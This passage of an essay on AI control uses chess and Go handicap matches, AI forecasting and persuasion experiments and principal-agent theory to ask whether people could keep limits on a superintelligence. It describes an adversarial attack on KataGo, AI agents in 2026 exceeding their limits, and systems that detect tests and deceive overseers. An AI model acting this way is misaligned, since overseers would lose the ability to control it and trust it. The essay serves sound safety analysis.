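Critics objected that he had tested the wrong kind of skill. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will find the best reply, and its developers tune it for level games. When it is a queen down, every move loses against best play, so it has no particular reason to prefer a confusing move to an obvious one. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* uses rock-paper-scissors to explain the difference. A player who picks at random with equal chances cannot be exploited, but she wins only a third of her games even against a child who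 always plays rock.

titotal quotes an estimate by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman that supports the critics. Kaufman reckoned that a player rated 1800 can probably give a knight to one rated 1400, who can give a knight to one rated 1100. If those steps roughly add up, a good club player might have had an even game against titotal after giving him two minor pieces. Stockfish, rated some 1,700 points above the club player, did no better than that against titotal when it played without its two bishops. titotal suspected that a grandmaster might beat him at odds where Stockfish failed, by choosing traps that an amateur would find difficult.

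### Bots trained to play from behind

The Leela volunteers then built what the critics had asked for by retraining Leela's neural network on knight-odds games against a program that imitates strong human players (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). The new version played 18 unofficial games at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, who had 15 minutes per game plus 10 seconds per move. Leela won 14, drew 2 and lost 2. The best earlier result against grandmasters at this handicap was by another program, Komodo Dragon, which won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 over three matches.

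Two matches in 2024 give a rough idea of how much the training mattered. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports that David Navara beat an early version at knight odds in March, with six wins, two losses and two draws. In December Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost identical to Navara's, won one game against the retrained version, lost six and drew seven. The human score fell from 70% to 32%, a change of nearly 300 points by the Elo formula. However, the matches total only 24 games, and Liang played more of his at high speed.

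Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, lost 14–2 to the chess engine Leela even though it started each game without a knight (Kaufman 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). These were blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. Other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version. When Leela started without a rook instead, Nakamura did better but still lost, 9½–4½ (Kaufman 2025, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*). He had expected the larger handicap to make more difference.

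| Date | Human side | Bot starts without | Human's time (minutes + seconds per move) | Bot's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Lenderman | Knight | 15 + 10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| May 2025 | Nakamura | Knight | 3 + 2 | 13, 2, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Nakamura | Rook | 3 + 2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | Rook | 90 + 30 | 18, 8, 5 |

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence because the organisers offered prize money, took precautions against cheating and gave people plenty of time. The bot scored 71% and had a performance rating of 2321, close to master strength, even though it started without a rook. It played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. Many of its opponents were in their teens or early twenties, and players that age are often stronger than their ratings, so 2321 may be too low.

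In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could beat the bot over 30 consecutive blitz games. In each game the bot gave up its queen in return for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that international masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games, with three minutes per player plus one second per move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead. He won 20 to 14, after a losing score on his first day. The runner-up lost 25 to 32. An early version of the bot was rated only about 2250 on Lichess's scale, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. Kaufman now put the bot at about 2800, but the earlier rating was for slower games, which favour people.

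Most of these figures come from Kaufman or others on the project. Kaufman supplies the computers, chooses the networks and tunes the settings, so he is not a neutral source. But the games are public, and The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) also reported the 14–2 result.

Forecasts based on level games were partly right. The essay *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimated that a pawn is worth about 200 Elo points, so a program rated 3500 should play at about 1500 without its queen, and a grandmaster should beat it easily. Kaufman (2024) reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, rated about 2480, scored 94% at queen odds with ten minutes per game. But that score implies the bot played at about 2000, not 1500, and it has improved since. By late 2025, people needed nearly international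 master strength to break even with it at queen odds in blitz.

### Why thinking harder made the bot worse

A program like Leela looks ahead by exploring a tree of possible moves and replies. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) tested two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent and showed that examining more positions improved play only up to a point.

| Positions examined per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
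|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

As an ordinary search continues, it concentrates increasingly on the opponent's best replies. With enough computing, it finds the refutation of every trap, rates every move as hopeless, and picks the one that would hold out longest against a perfect player. The volunteers had therefore limited the queen-odds bot to 800 positions a move, very few for a modern program.

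Joshi's version starts the same way, but after a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, it stops updating the mix of replies it expects there. Further computation then improves the bot's own moves while the imagined opponent stays as fallible as before. This change gained the bots about 150 Elo points against people online.

Stockfish's failure against titotal therefore showed how a program performs when it makes wrong assumptions about its opponent, not the limit of what skill can do without a queen. Finding out how large a handicap will hold a capable agent requires testing one that is good at playing under that handicap, and nobody had built such an agent for chess before 2024.

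### Complications, exchanges and time

A player who starts a queen down will lose to correct play, however skilled she is. The bot's wins at such odds therefore all depend on human mistakes, and its skill consists largely in making those mistakes likely. In terms of the four premises needed for getting round a limit, no way round exists until the opponent creates one by making a mistake.

It does this by keeping the position complicated. In Jerusalem, people usually lost in positions where a master with enough time would usually have found the right move, but sooner or later he missed something. They rarely lost through obvious blunders. One serious error made the game close, and smaller errors then decided it. Lichess measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with less than 97% accuracy, and some people lost with over 90%.

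In their five wins, the humans traded pieces to reach an endgame where their extra material was decisive, which was also titotal's method. Kaufman explains that it is better to be behind by 9 to 8 than by 5 to 4. The bot therefore avoids even exchanges where it can. In the queen-for-knight games, it often aimed for blocked positions where its opponent could hardly make progress without giving back some material.

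More thinking time also helps the weaker side. In blitz at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, the bot's performance rating was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in the long games in Jerusalem. The bot moved quickly in both, so the extra time in the long games went to its human opponents. The comparison is imperfect because the blitz opponents were much stronger, and the bot tends to get higher performance ratings against stronger players. When it is far behind, it often allows an early draw by repetition, which weaker players accept. The Leela Chess Zero project also estimates the usual difference in quality between blitz and classical chess at about 500 points, so most of the gap may reflect how much better people play when they have time to think.

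Smaller comparisons also show humans doing better with more time. Liang lost six of ten blitz games and drew the rest, but in four slower games he won one and drew three. Benjamin scored only about 10% at knight odds in practice games with ten minutes each, then played a match with an hour per game. Kaufman (2025) reports in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that the bot did poorly on the first day but won the rest of the match by one game after the team let it search somewhat deeper.

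The chess programmer Christopher Whittington has argued that blitz results prove nothing, since anyone can overlook a simple threat at that speed. Kaufman (2026) replied in *Queen for Knight challenge* that strong players will rarely play long games for a small prize, that undetected cheating is easier in long games, and that one can allow for the difference in speed by taking several hundred points off the bot's rating. Whittington's objection is a good one if the question is how well people understand chess, but mistakes made in a hurry are part of what we want to measure when we ask whether people can hold on to an advantage under pressure.

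### Superhuman programs with a blind spot

People can also learn a particular program's weaknesses. Xiong credited his success partly to practice against the queen-odds bot. A player writing on Lichess found he could beat the knight-odds bot by choosing sharp openings and learning by trial and error which lines gave him a decisive advantage. The volunteers also adapt the bots, regularly removing opening moves that have led to losses.

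The most extreme case comes from the board game Go, where the weaker side needed no material advantage. KataGo is a program that plays far better than any professional. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength. It won without playing good Go. It got KataGo to form a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo failed to detect the danger until it was too late. The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked on the research, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

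KataGo's developers responded by training it on such positions. In 2024 members of the same research group tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three in most games, usually with another version of the ring.

So an agent can be far better than people on average and still have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. This gives overseers some hope, but the researchers had a great advantage in finding the weakness because they could play as often as they liked against a frozen copy of KataGo, which learned nothing from losing. Overseers might be able to test copies of an AI in the same way before releasing it, but this would be much less reliable with an agent that noticed the trick and changed its play.

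### How far the comparison goes

Chess forbids most of what a capable agent might do in the world. A bot that is a queen down can't bring in a replacement from outside the game, win over enemy pieces, hide the fact that a game is under way, or use its faster thinking to take extra turns. titotal acknowledges that secrets, new technology, betrayal and a wider choice of strategies all favour the more intelligent side. A reader of the essay on forecasting suggested comparing noughts and crosses with chess and then Go. Noughts and crosses offers almost no choice of strategy, so a careful child can draw with any opponent. Skill seems to count for more in games that allow more strategies, and the world allows more than any of these games.

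Other features of chess give the bot advantages that an agent in the real world would lack. The bot knows the rules exactly and can try out thousands of continuations before it moves, whereas an agent in the world would have incomplete information and would have to run slow experiments. The bot's opponent plays alone against a clock and may lose the game through a single slip. A bank, by contrast, can require a second signature on a large payment and reverse some mistaken payments the next morning. People can also step outside the rules, for instance by cutting the power, which Nakamura could not do when he was losing. On the other hand, Nakamura could start a new game after each defeat, but people could not recover from some defeats in the real world.

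The amount of material that a given advantage in skill can offset in chess doesn't carry over to other conflicts either. Even within chess it varies a good deal. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) equates each further point of missing material with only about 70 Elo points, roughly a third of the figure used in the forecast. Outside chess, nobody knows what advantage would be equivalent to a queen. titotal thinks the human advantage could be enormous if people caught a rogue AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers and all the world's armed forces were against it. A reader replied that a superintelligent AI would not let people discover the conflict until it had already won.

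Material also helps only a player who knows how to use it. Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points to an international master, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. When titotal was a child, his father played him without a queen and still won many of the games.

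## How ability becomes power over people and institutions

Skill at prediction and planning becomes power over people only when the agent also has knowledge of its surroundings, access to things it can change, resources, allies and time. Unlike a chess player, who starts with a full set of pieces, an agent in the world has to obtain whatever it uses, and people can sometimes refuse to provide it.

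Suppose the owner of a small building firm hires a bookkeeper who is much cleverer than she is and wants the firm's money for himself. She can keep the password to the main account from him. He can't infer a random password from other information, though he might work out from her tax return that a second account exists. She can give him a login that shows payments but can't make them, which security engineers call least privilege. She can give him no budget and require a second signature from somebody he never meets. She can also limit his time. Many banks make staff in sensitive posts take two weeks' leave in a row, because some frauds fail when nobody is there to maintain them.

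However, the bookkeeper can often trade one of these things for another. A colleague who trusts him may lend him her login, and a little money may pay for a lawyer. An overseer therefore has to consider what the agent could turn its present means into, and how quickly. Forecasting and persuasion are especially useful here, because forecasting can turn knowledge into money and persuasion can turn a conversation into access or an ally. If people are already about as good at both skills as anyone can be, an agent far more intelligent than its overseers could still gain power slowly.

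### The case that people with tools are hard to beat

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think trained people are close to the limit in both. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) begins by separating intelligence from power, the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their prehistoric ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

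Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They see two steps to disaster, from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to make powerful systems benign. Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first step with audits, monitoring, least privilege and circuit breakers that stop a system when it crosses a safety threshold. In Bostrom's terms, they prefer capability control to motivation selection. They don't want a person to approve every action, because she would either start approving actions without scrutiny or lose out to a less careful competitor.

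*AI as Normal Technology* also argues that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. It accepts that chess is an exception, since a person who helps a chess program can hardly do better than defer to it, but attributes this to speed, which it says matters in few other jobs. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. In slides with the same title, Narayanan argues that most tasks aren't like chess. He says that computational limits hold people back in chess, while writing is limited by the nature of the task and medical research by what is known.

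*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that this comparison is bound to favour people, because it credits "people with AI" with every improvement in AI. It cites Garry Kasparov, who defended teams of a person and a chess program until at least 2017, although the person had become useless by about 2013. It also notes that AI has far surpassed people at predicting protein structures, a task in which speed was not what limited people.

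The comparison assumes that the AI is on people's side, which is a more serious problem when we ask whether they could hold a superintelligent agent. The builder and her bookkeeper together may be a match for any other bookkeeper, but this doesn't protect her from her own bookkeeper. To hold a superintelligent agent with the help of AI, people would need other systems that were capable enough to help and would not collude with it.

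Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is that the same will be true of persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think human performance at both tasks is already near the limit and that most of the remaining error is due to chance.

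### Forecasting

In February 2026, professional forecasters at Metaculus, a platform where people and programs forecast real events, were still ahead of the AI systems. Metaculus projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI had drawn level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters. On 5 September, an AI won one of Metaculus's seasonal cups for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

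AI forecasting systems already earn money and advise institutions. FutureSearch, one of the start-ups behind them, made 6% between June and September on a portfolio of $100,000 by betting where its AI disagreed with a prediction market. A developer at another, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. That was the sixth-best return in that market's history, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user could earn, and the developer could open an account and place bets himself. Still, withholding money from an agent may not achieve much if it can forecast well and has somebody to bet for it. The Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest buyers of such forecasts, and that a third start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

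These results are limited evidence against the prediction, because the cup is not a strict test of it. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with Preseen and might be expected to talk up such tournaments, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he compares them to exhibition matches. He adds that top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the contest is not simply between people and machines. The cups also cover much more than geopolitics, and he doesn't describe any contest against a trained team.

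Parity is also compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If the best people are near the limit, AI systems should catch up with them and then improve very little. If the limit is much higher, the systems should keep improving at roughly their recent pace. The results up to September 2026 aren't enough to tell which is true, but another year or two of results might be.

In a 2015 study described by the Hindustan Times, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Ordinary forecasters, a group that includes most overseers, were therefore well short of the limit on how accurately events can be predicted.

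The most useful forecasts for an agent trying to gain power are conditional ones, which predict what will happen if it does one thing rather than another. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters on these questions, so the evidence for superhuman forecasting is weakest for the kind that planning most requires.

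### Persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is stronger, because it comes from controlled experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

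| Persuaders | Preparation | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues and did about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 |
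| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | Instructions to persuade with information | About 13 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard, because the best won £1,000 and each conversation earned them a bonus based on how they did relative to the AI. No individual human persuader was estimated to do better than the AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

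The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up.

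This is a rare measurement of what a human-imposed limit achieves. Capping the length and speed of the AI's messages removed its entire advantage over the experts, but still left it as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The cap would also make the AI much less useful for other work, and a more intelligent agent might choose better arguments instead of sending more of them.

In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while professional canvassers, whose firm had collected for the same charity for years, raised it by 7 pence. But the effects faded. When the researchers asked participants again five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.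 After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

None of this quite tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own self-interest. They had already discussed an earlier study in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity, and thought it was weak evidence about dangerous tasks because people often give to charity anyway. Giving up part of £1 is weaker evidence still. Hackenburg and colleagues also disabled copying and pasting, so human persuaders could not use prepared answers, which might count as one of the "simple automated tools" in the prediction about forecasting. But the results count against the broader view that experts are near the limit of persuasion, since the AI moved opinions about 50% further than champion debaters did.

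*AI is not normal technology* argues that AI can already persuade people to harm themselves, and cites suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. These cases don't show how often this happens or whether a person in the chatbot's place would have had less influence.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that by "normal" they don't mean mundane or predictable, but the guide came too early to address these results. Their original essay comes closer to an answer. In it, they were unsure how much to allow for minor human limitations such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. Slow typing could perhaps be another. Allowing for such limitations would rescue the claim that people reason about as well as anyone could, but a prisoner who never tires of arguing could still get a guard to let him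 out.

The average effect of a conversation may also matter less than how many people the agent can reach. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would agree to help it with something seriously wrong. If it could approach 50,000 people independently, its chance of finding at least one helper would be 1 − 0.9999<sup>50,000</sup>, or more than 99%. With only five carefully chosen people, the chance would be about 0.05%. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms already restrict reach by making users prove who they are. An overseer who can't make a guard immune to persuasion may still be able to control how many people the agent talks to.

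### Weaker parties who govern abler ones

People often govern those who know more than they do. A company's board understands the business less well than the chief executive does, but it can dismiss him. A patient may not know whether her surgeon's plan is sound, but she can ask a second surgeon, and a licensing body can bar the first from practicing. States regulate firms that know far more about their own products than any ministry does.

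These arrangements can fail for years without anyone noticing. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test and kept pollution low during the test. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads, and in 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The affair cost it tens of billions of dollars.

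Narayanan and Kapoor argue that long before anyone let an AI system make important decisions, it would have to prove itself in less important ones. A robot that broke traffic laws because somebody told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never get that far. This is a good answer to fears about a system too literal-minded to understand its instructions, but a system that recognised when it was being tested could pass as Volkswagen's cars did. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", noting that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect it. The regulators could have examined Volkswagen's software too, but they would have had to suspect something and know what to look for.

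The weaker parties in these examples can get help from someone about as capable as the agent, such as a second surgeon or a team of engineers with their own instruments. They also control something the agent needs, like a salary, a licence or permission to sell cars. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who assume that advanced AI will simply dissolve human institutions, and I agree that institutions wouldn't disappear as soon as somebody cleverer arrived. But no human expert could review a superintelligence's plans with as much skill as went into making them. The overseer would need help from other AI systems, or would have to reject any plan she couldn't check.

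### What principal-agent theory covers

Economists call the owner of the building firm a principal and her bookkeeper an agent. Principal-agent theory studies how she can get him to serve her interests when she can't see everything he does. A central concept is agency rent, which is what he gets beyond the least he would have accepted for the job.

In a simple version, the bookkeeper needs £100 to make up for the effort of working honestly. The accounts balance with probability p if he works and with a lower probability q if he shirks, and the owner sees only whether they balance. She pays him a bonus when they do and nothing when they don't. He will work only if the bonus multiplied by (p − q) is at least £100, so she must offer at least £100/(p − q). At that minimum, he expects to gain a rent of £100 × q/(p − q) after subtracting £100 for his effort.

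If the accounts balance 90% of the time when the agent works and 30% of the time when he shirks, his rent is £50. If the accounts are so obscure that the second figure is 60%, his rent rises to £200. An agent whose work is harder to judge can therefore extract more, even if he never breaks a rule. Competition reduces the rent, since the owner can hire someone who asks for less.

Paul Christiano described a future in which AI systems that seek influence gradually gain it until people lose control. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this did not fit what economists know about agency failures. In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Stuart Armstrong responded that human agents do betray their principals when they can get away with it. He thought Hanson's argument depended entirely on institutions or rivals being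 able to stop the AI.

For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched the literature and consulted several economists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the opposite case, such as a firm that exploits its customers' mistakes. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract and that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The model above, for example, lets the bookkeeper work or shirk, but doesn't include the possibility that he empties the account and flees.

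That option would be easy to add, but the result would follow directly from adding it. The microeconomist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that this may be why his colleagues pay little attention to such cases. He warned against reading the literature as proof that such cases can't happen. Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing theory provides little evidence for or against the disasters people fear from AI.

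Hanson was not persuaded, and replied in the comments on their post that real agency relationships are full of things the principal hasn't thought of, and that simple models such as supply and demand are useful even when their conclusions follow directly. He thinks people who say AI is radically different should have to make the case. He is right that ignorant principals usually survive, which is some evidence that ignorance alone is not fatal. But their agents were humans with roughly human abilities, living among other people who could catch them. We can't learn much from them about an agent far more capable than everybody who might catch it.

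Christiano himself doesn't expect AI systems to earn unusually large rents. He expects them to earn ordinary ones and become collectively rich, so that people's share of influence over the future shrinks even as their absolute wealth grows. He compares this with the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. An AI that became powerful in this way would not have to get around any limit, because its power would come from accumulated earnings.

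Carlier and Davidson also suggest that people would soon stop using AI systems if they couldn't enforce agreements with them. A commenter objected that this assumes people would notice in time, which is part of what is in dispute. Another argued that we direct an AI by giving it motives, not by signing a contract, so enforcement is not a problem if we get the motives right. But writing down everything we want is no easier for motives than for contracts. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) points out that contracts between people are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be. For example, a farmer's contract to sell peas may not cover what happens if the peas are rotten.

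In a footnote, Carlier and Davidson suggest that military security may be a closer comparison than anything in economics, since guards have sometimes killed the leaders they protected. Officers of the Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41. They had weapons, allies and access to him, so they did not need to be cleverer than he was.

### Gorillas, cats and emus

In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell uses gorillas to illustrate the danger. Millions of years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and the gorillas' survival now depends on what we decide to do. Most people bear them no ill will, and we never had to fight a war against them, but we cleared the forest for our own purposes and they could not stop us.

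Gorillas, however, did not design humans, and they had no chance to choose our goals or test us before we entered their forests. Our ancestors also gained their advantage very slowly, by accumulating tools and knowledge over many generations. A single unarmed person who met a gorilla would have no power over it. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that intelligence is not yet power, although gorillas still ended up under human control.

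*Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), a talk by the programmer Maciej Cegłowski, offers counterexamples in which greater intelligence does not give humans control over animals. Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have tried force, but a cat can resist strongly. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce the number of emus on farmland, but the birds scattered and outlasted them.

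These examples are less reassuring than they sound. Hawking could have asked somebody else to put the cat in the carrier. An agent that can only talk also has far more influence over us than Hawking had over a cat, because people respond to arguments, promises and threats, while a cat understands almost nothing that people tell it. The emus did defeat the soldiers, but they never decided where the farms went, and farmers later used bounties and fences against them with more success. A fair comparison would have emus trying to enforce limits on Australians, since humans would be the less intelligent side.

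Cegłowski has a better argument from the television comedy *Gilligan's Island*, in which a brilliant professor, stranded with six other people, can build a radio out of coconuts but can't build a boat. Cegłowski thinks that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, they would need centuries to start making microchips again. Much of what we call human intelligence is spread across libraries, factories and millions of specialists, and an isolated superintelligence would lack most of that. But a system that had learned from much of what people have written, and could order parts and hire workers over the internet, would not be isolated. The argument gives good reason to expect boxing to reduce an agent's power, provided its overseers resist the temptation to connect it to the world.

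Counting the examples on each side won't tell us which category a superintelligence would belong to. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) makes a similar point about patterns of human error. Many people had wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. The animal cases differ mainly in whether the cleverer side had hands, helpers and time, and overseers can influence these when they set up a system.

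### Why the events of 2026 don't settle the matter

In 2026, AI agents from several laboratories exceeded the limits people had set for them. Developers responded by pausing some of their training, and OpenAI shelved the planned release of a new model.

The incidents show that limits can fail even against systems well short of superintelligence. But a failure may be due as much to a careless overseer as to a capable agent, and people might set much stricter limits for a system they seriously feared. We also know only about the cases that somebody detected, so we can't tell how often agents exceed their limits unnoticed.

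The pauses show that developers could still stop their systems and were sometimes willing to accept the setback. This is encouraging about the developers, but it is little evidence of what would happen with an agent that could foresee a pause, wanted to avoid it and had allies or copies beyond the developers' reach. If the builder dismisses a bookkeeper for looking at the wrong files, she still doesn't know whether she could dismiss one who had already bought a share of the firm.

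## Whether greater intelligence changes what an agent wants

Many people expect a superintelligent agent to be moral. They reason that if it understood physics and strategy better than any human, it would surely also understand that hurting people is wrong. The limits humans set would then matter much less, because the agent would not want to do what those limits forbid.

The orthogonality thesis is that we can't count on greater intelligence to change what an agent wants. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. (A point's position along one orthogonal axis doesn't determine its position along the other.) His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and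 which turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

### Three versions of the thesis

People use the thesis to make three claims of different strength:

1. Highly intelligent agents with almost any final goal are possible.
2. If people can build such agents at all, they can build them with almost any final goal.
3. The superintelligent agents that people actually build are likely to have goals that clash with human welfare.

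Bostrom's wording covers only what is possible. If a superintelligence could have bad goals, that would refute the view that it must be moral, but it wouldn't show that developers can build such an agent or which goals they will give it. MIRI's prediction of human extinction therefore needs the further claim that bad goals are likely, which requires its own evidence about how developers train AI systems. The possibility of bad goals removes only one reason for confidence, the hope that intelligence would correct an AI's goals by itself.

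Optimists can accept that a murderous superintelligence is possible and still think that good goals usually come with intelligence. Developers who hope to make a safe superintelligence rely on the claim that one could be built with any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI safety, points out that this claim implies people could build a kind AI, but also that an AI given the wrong goals would not become kind on its own.

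None of these claims is about whether a particular agent would keep its goal as it became more intelligent. Similarly, people of every age hold every political opinion, but this doesn't show that nobody's opinions change with age.

The words "more or less" leave room for exceptions. Bostrom allows that a very simple mind could not have a very complicated goal. Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* also excludes goals that would cripple any agent, such as one that takes twenty years to consult, and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence. For example, an agent that wanted above all to be less efficient might start out intelligent but would soon become less so. These exceptions give little reason for optimism, because making paperclips is a simple goal that doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

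### Hume, and paperclips for pay

The oldest argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. He held that reason can tell us how to get what we want but can't by itself make us want anything. It would not be contrary to reason, he said, to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. He also noticed that writers on morality slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. "It is sunny" doesn't imply "I ought to go outside" without a premise such as "it is good to be warm".

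Arbital applies this to the paperclip maker. The number of paperclips a plan would produce is a purely factual question, so an agent that always carries out the plan with the highest number never has to consider whether paperclips are worth making. It could know everything about why people value their lives, but this knowledge would affect its choices only by helping it predict what people would do.

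Many philosophers reject Hume's view and think that some beliefs can motivate us by themselves. Bostrom replies that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view, because an agent might have other desires strong enough to outweigh those beliefs. A smoker's belief that she ought to stop may give her a motive to stop, but she may still want the cigarette more.

In Arbital's preferred argument, aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and we would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same practical questions, so it could presumably answer them just as well. Arbital concludes that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything, and that its goal would be no harder to pursue than paperclips are to make.

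This argument has a gap. A woman who makes paperclips for money brings to the job her curiosity, her fear of injury and much that she learned for other reasons. The aliens' offer shows that she can redirect her abilities towards paperclips, but not that an agent which had only ever wanted paperclips could have acquired those abilities. Arbital answers that the agent would take up science, or anything else useful, as a means to more paperclips. This works for an agent that is already clever enough to see what is useful, but doesn't explain how it became so clever.

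A sceptic might also suspect that the argument for the thesis proves too much. The range of possible minds is so vast that some of them presumably believe that 2 + 2 = 5, yet nobody expects a superintelligence to believe it. Arbital accepts that, for this reason, the number of possible minds shows very little. But believing false arithmetic makes an agent's predictions worse, and wanting paperclips does not. An agent that checks its beliefs against the evidence will eventually correct its arithmetic, but it can't discover by measurement that it has made too many paperclips.

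In comments on the entry, Paul Christiano said that 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high, but his doubts are not grounds for optimism. He suspected that powerful systems might be able to keep only certain kinds of goals, perhaps those that refer directly to their own sensory input, such as a reward signal. If some goals are impossible, he thought, human values are much more likely to be among them than making paperclips.

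### Building an agent to order

Armstrong tries to show how a highly intelligent agent could have any given goal. He first argues that this is possible in principle, using AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable hypothesis. Any measurable goal can serve as AIXI's reward, and it will pursue that reward about as well as any agent could. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines asking it to design a machine that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If it could succeed, then a real agent with that goal is physically possible.

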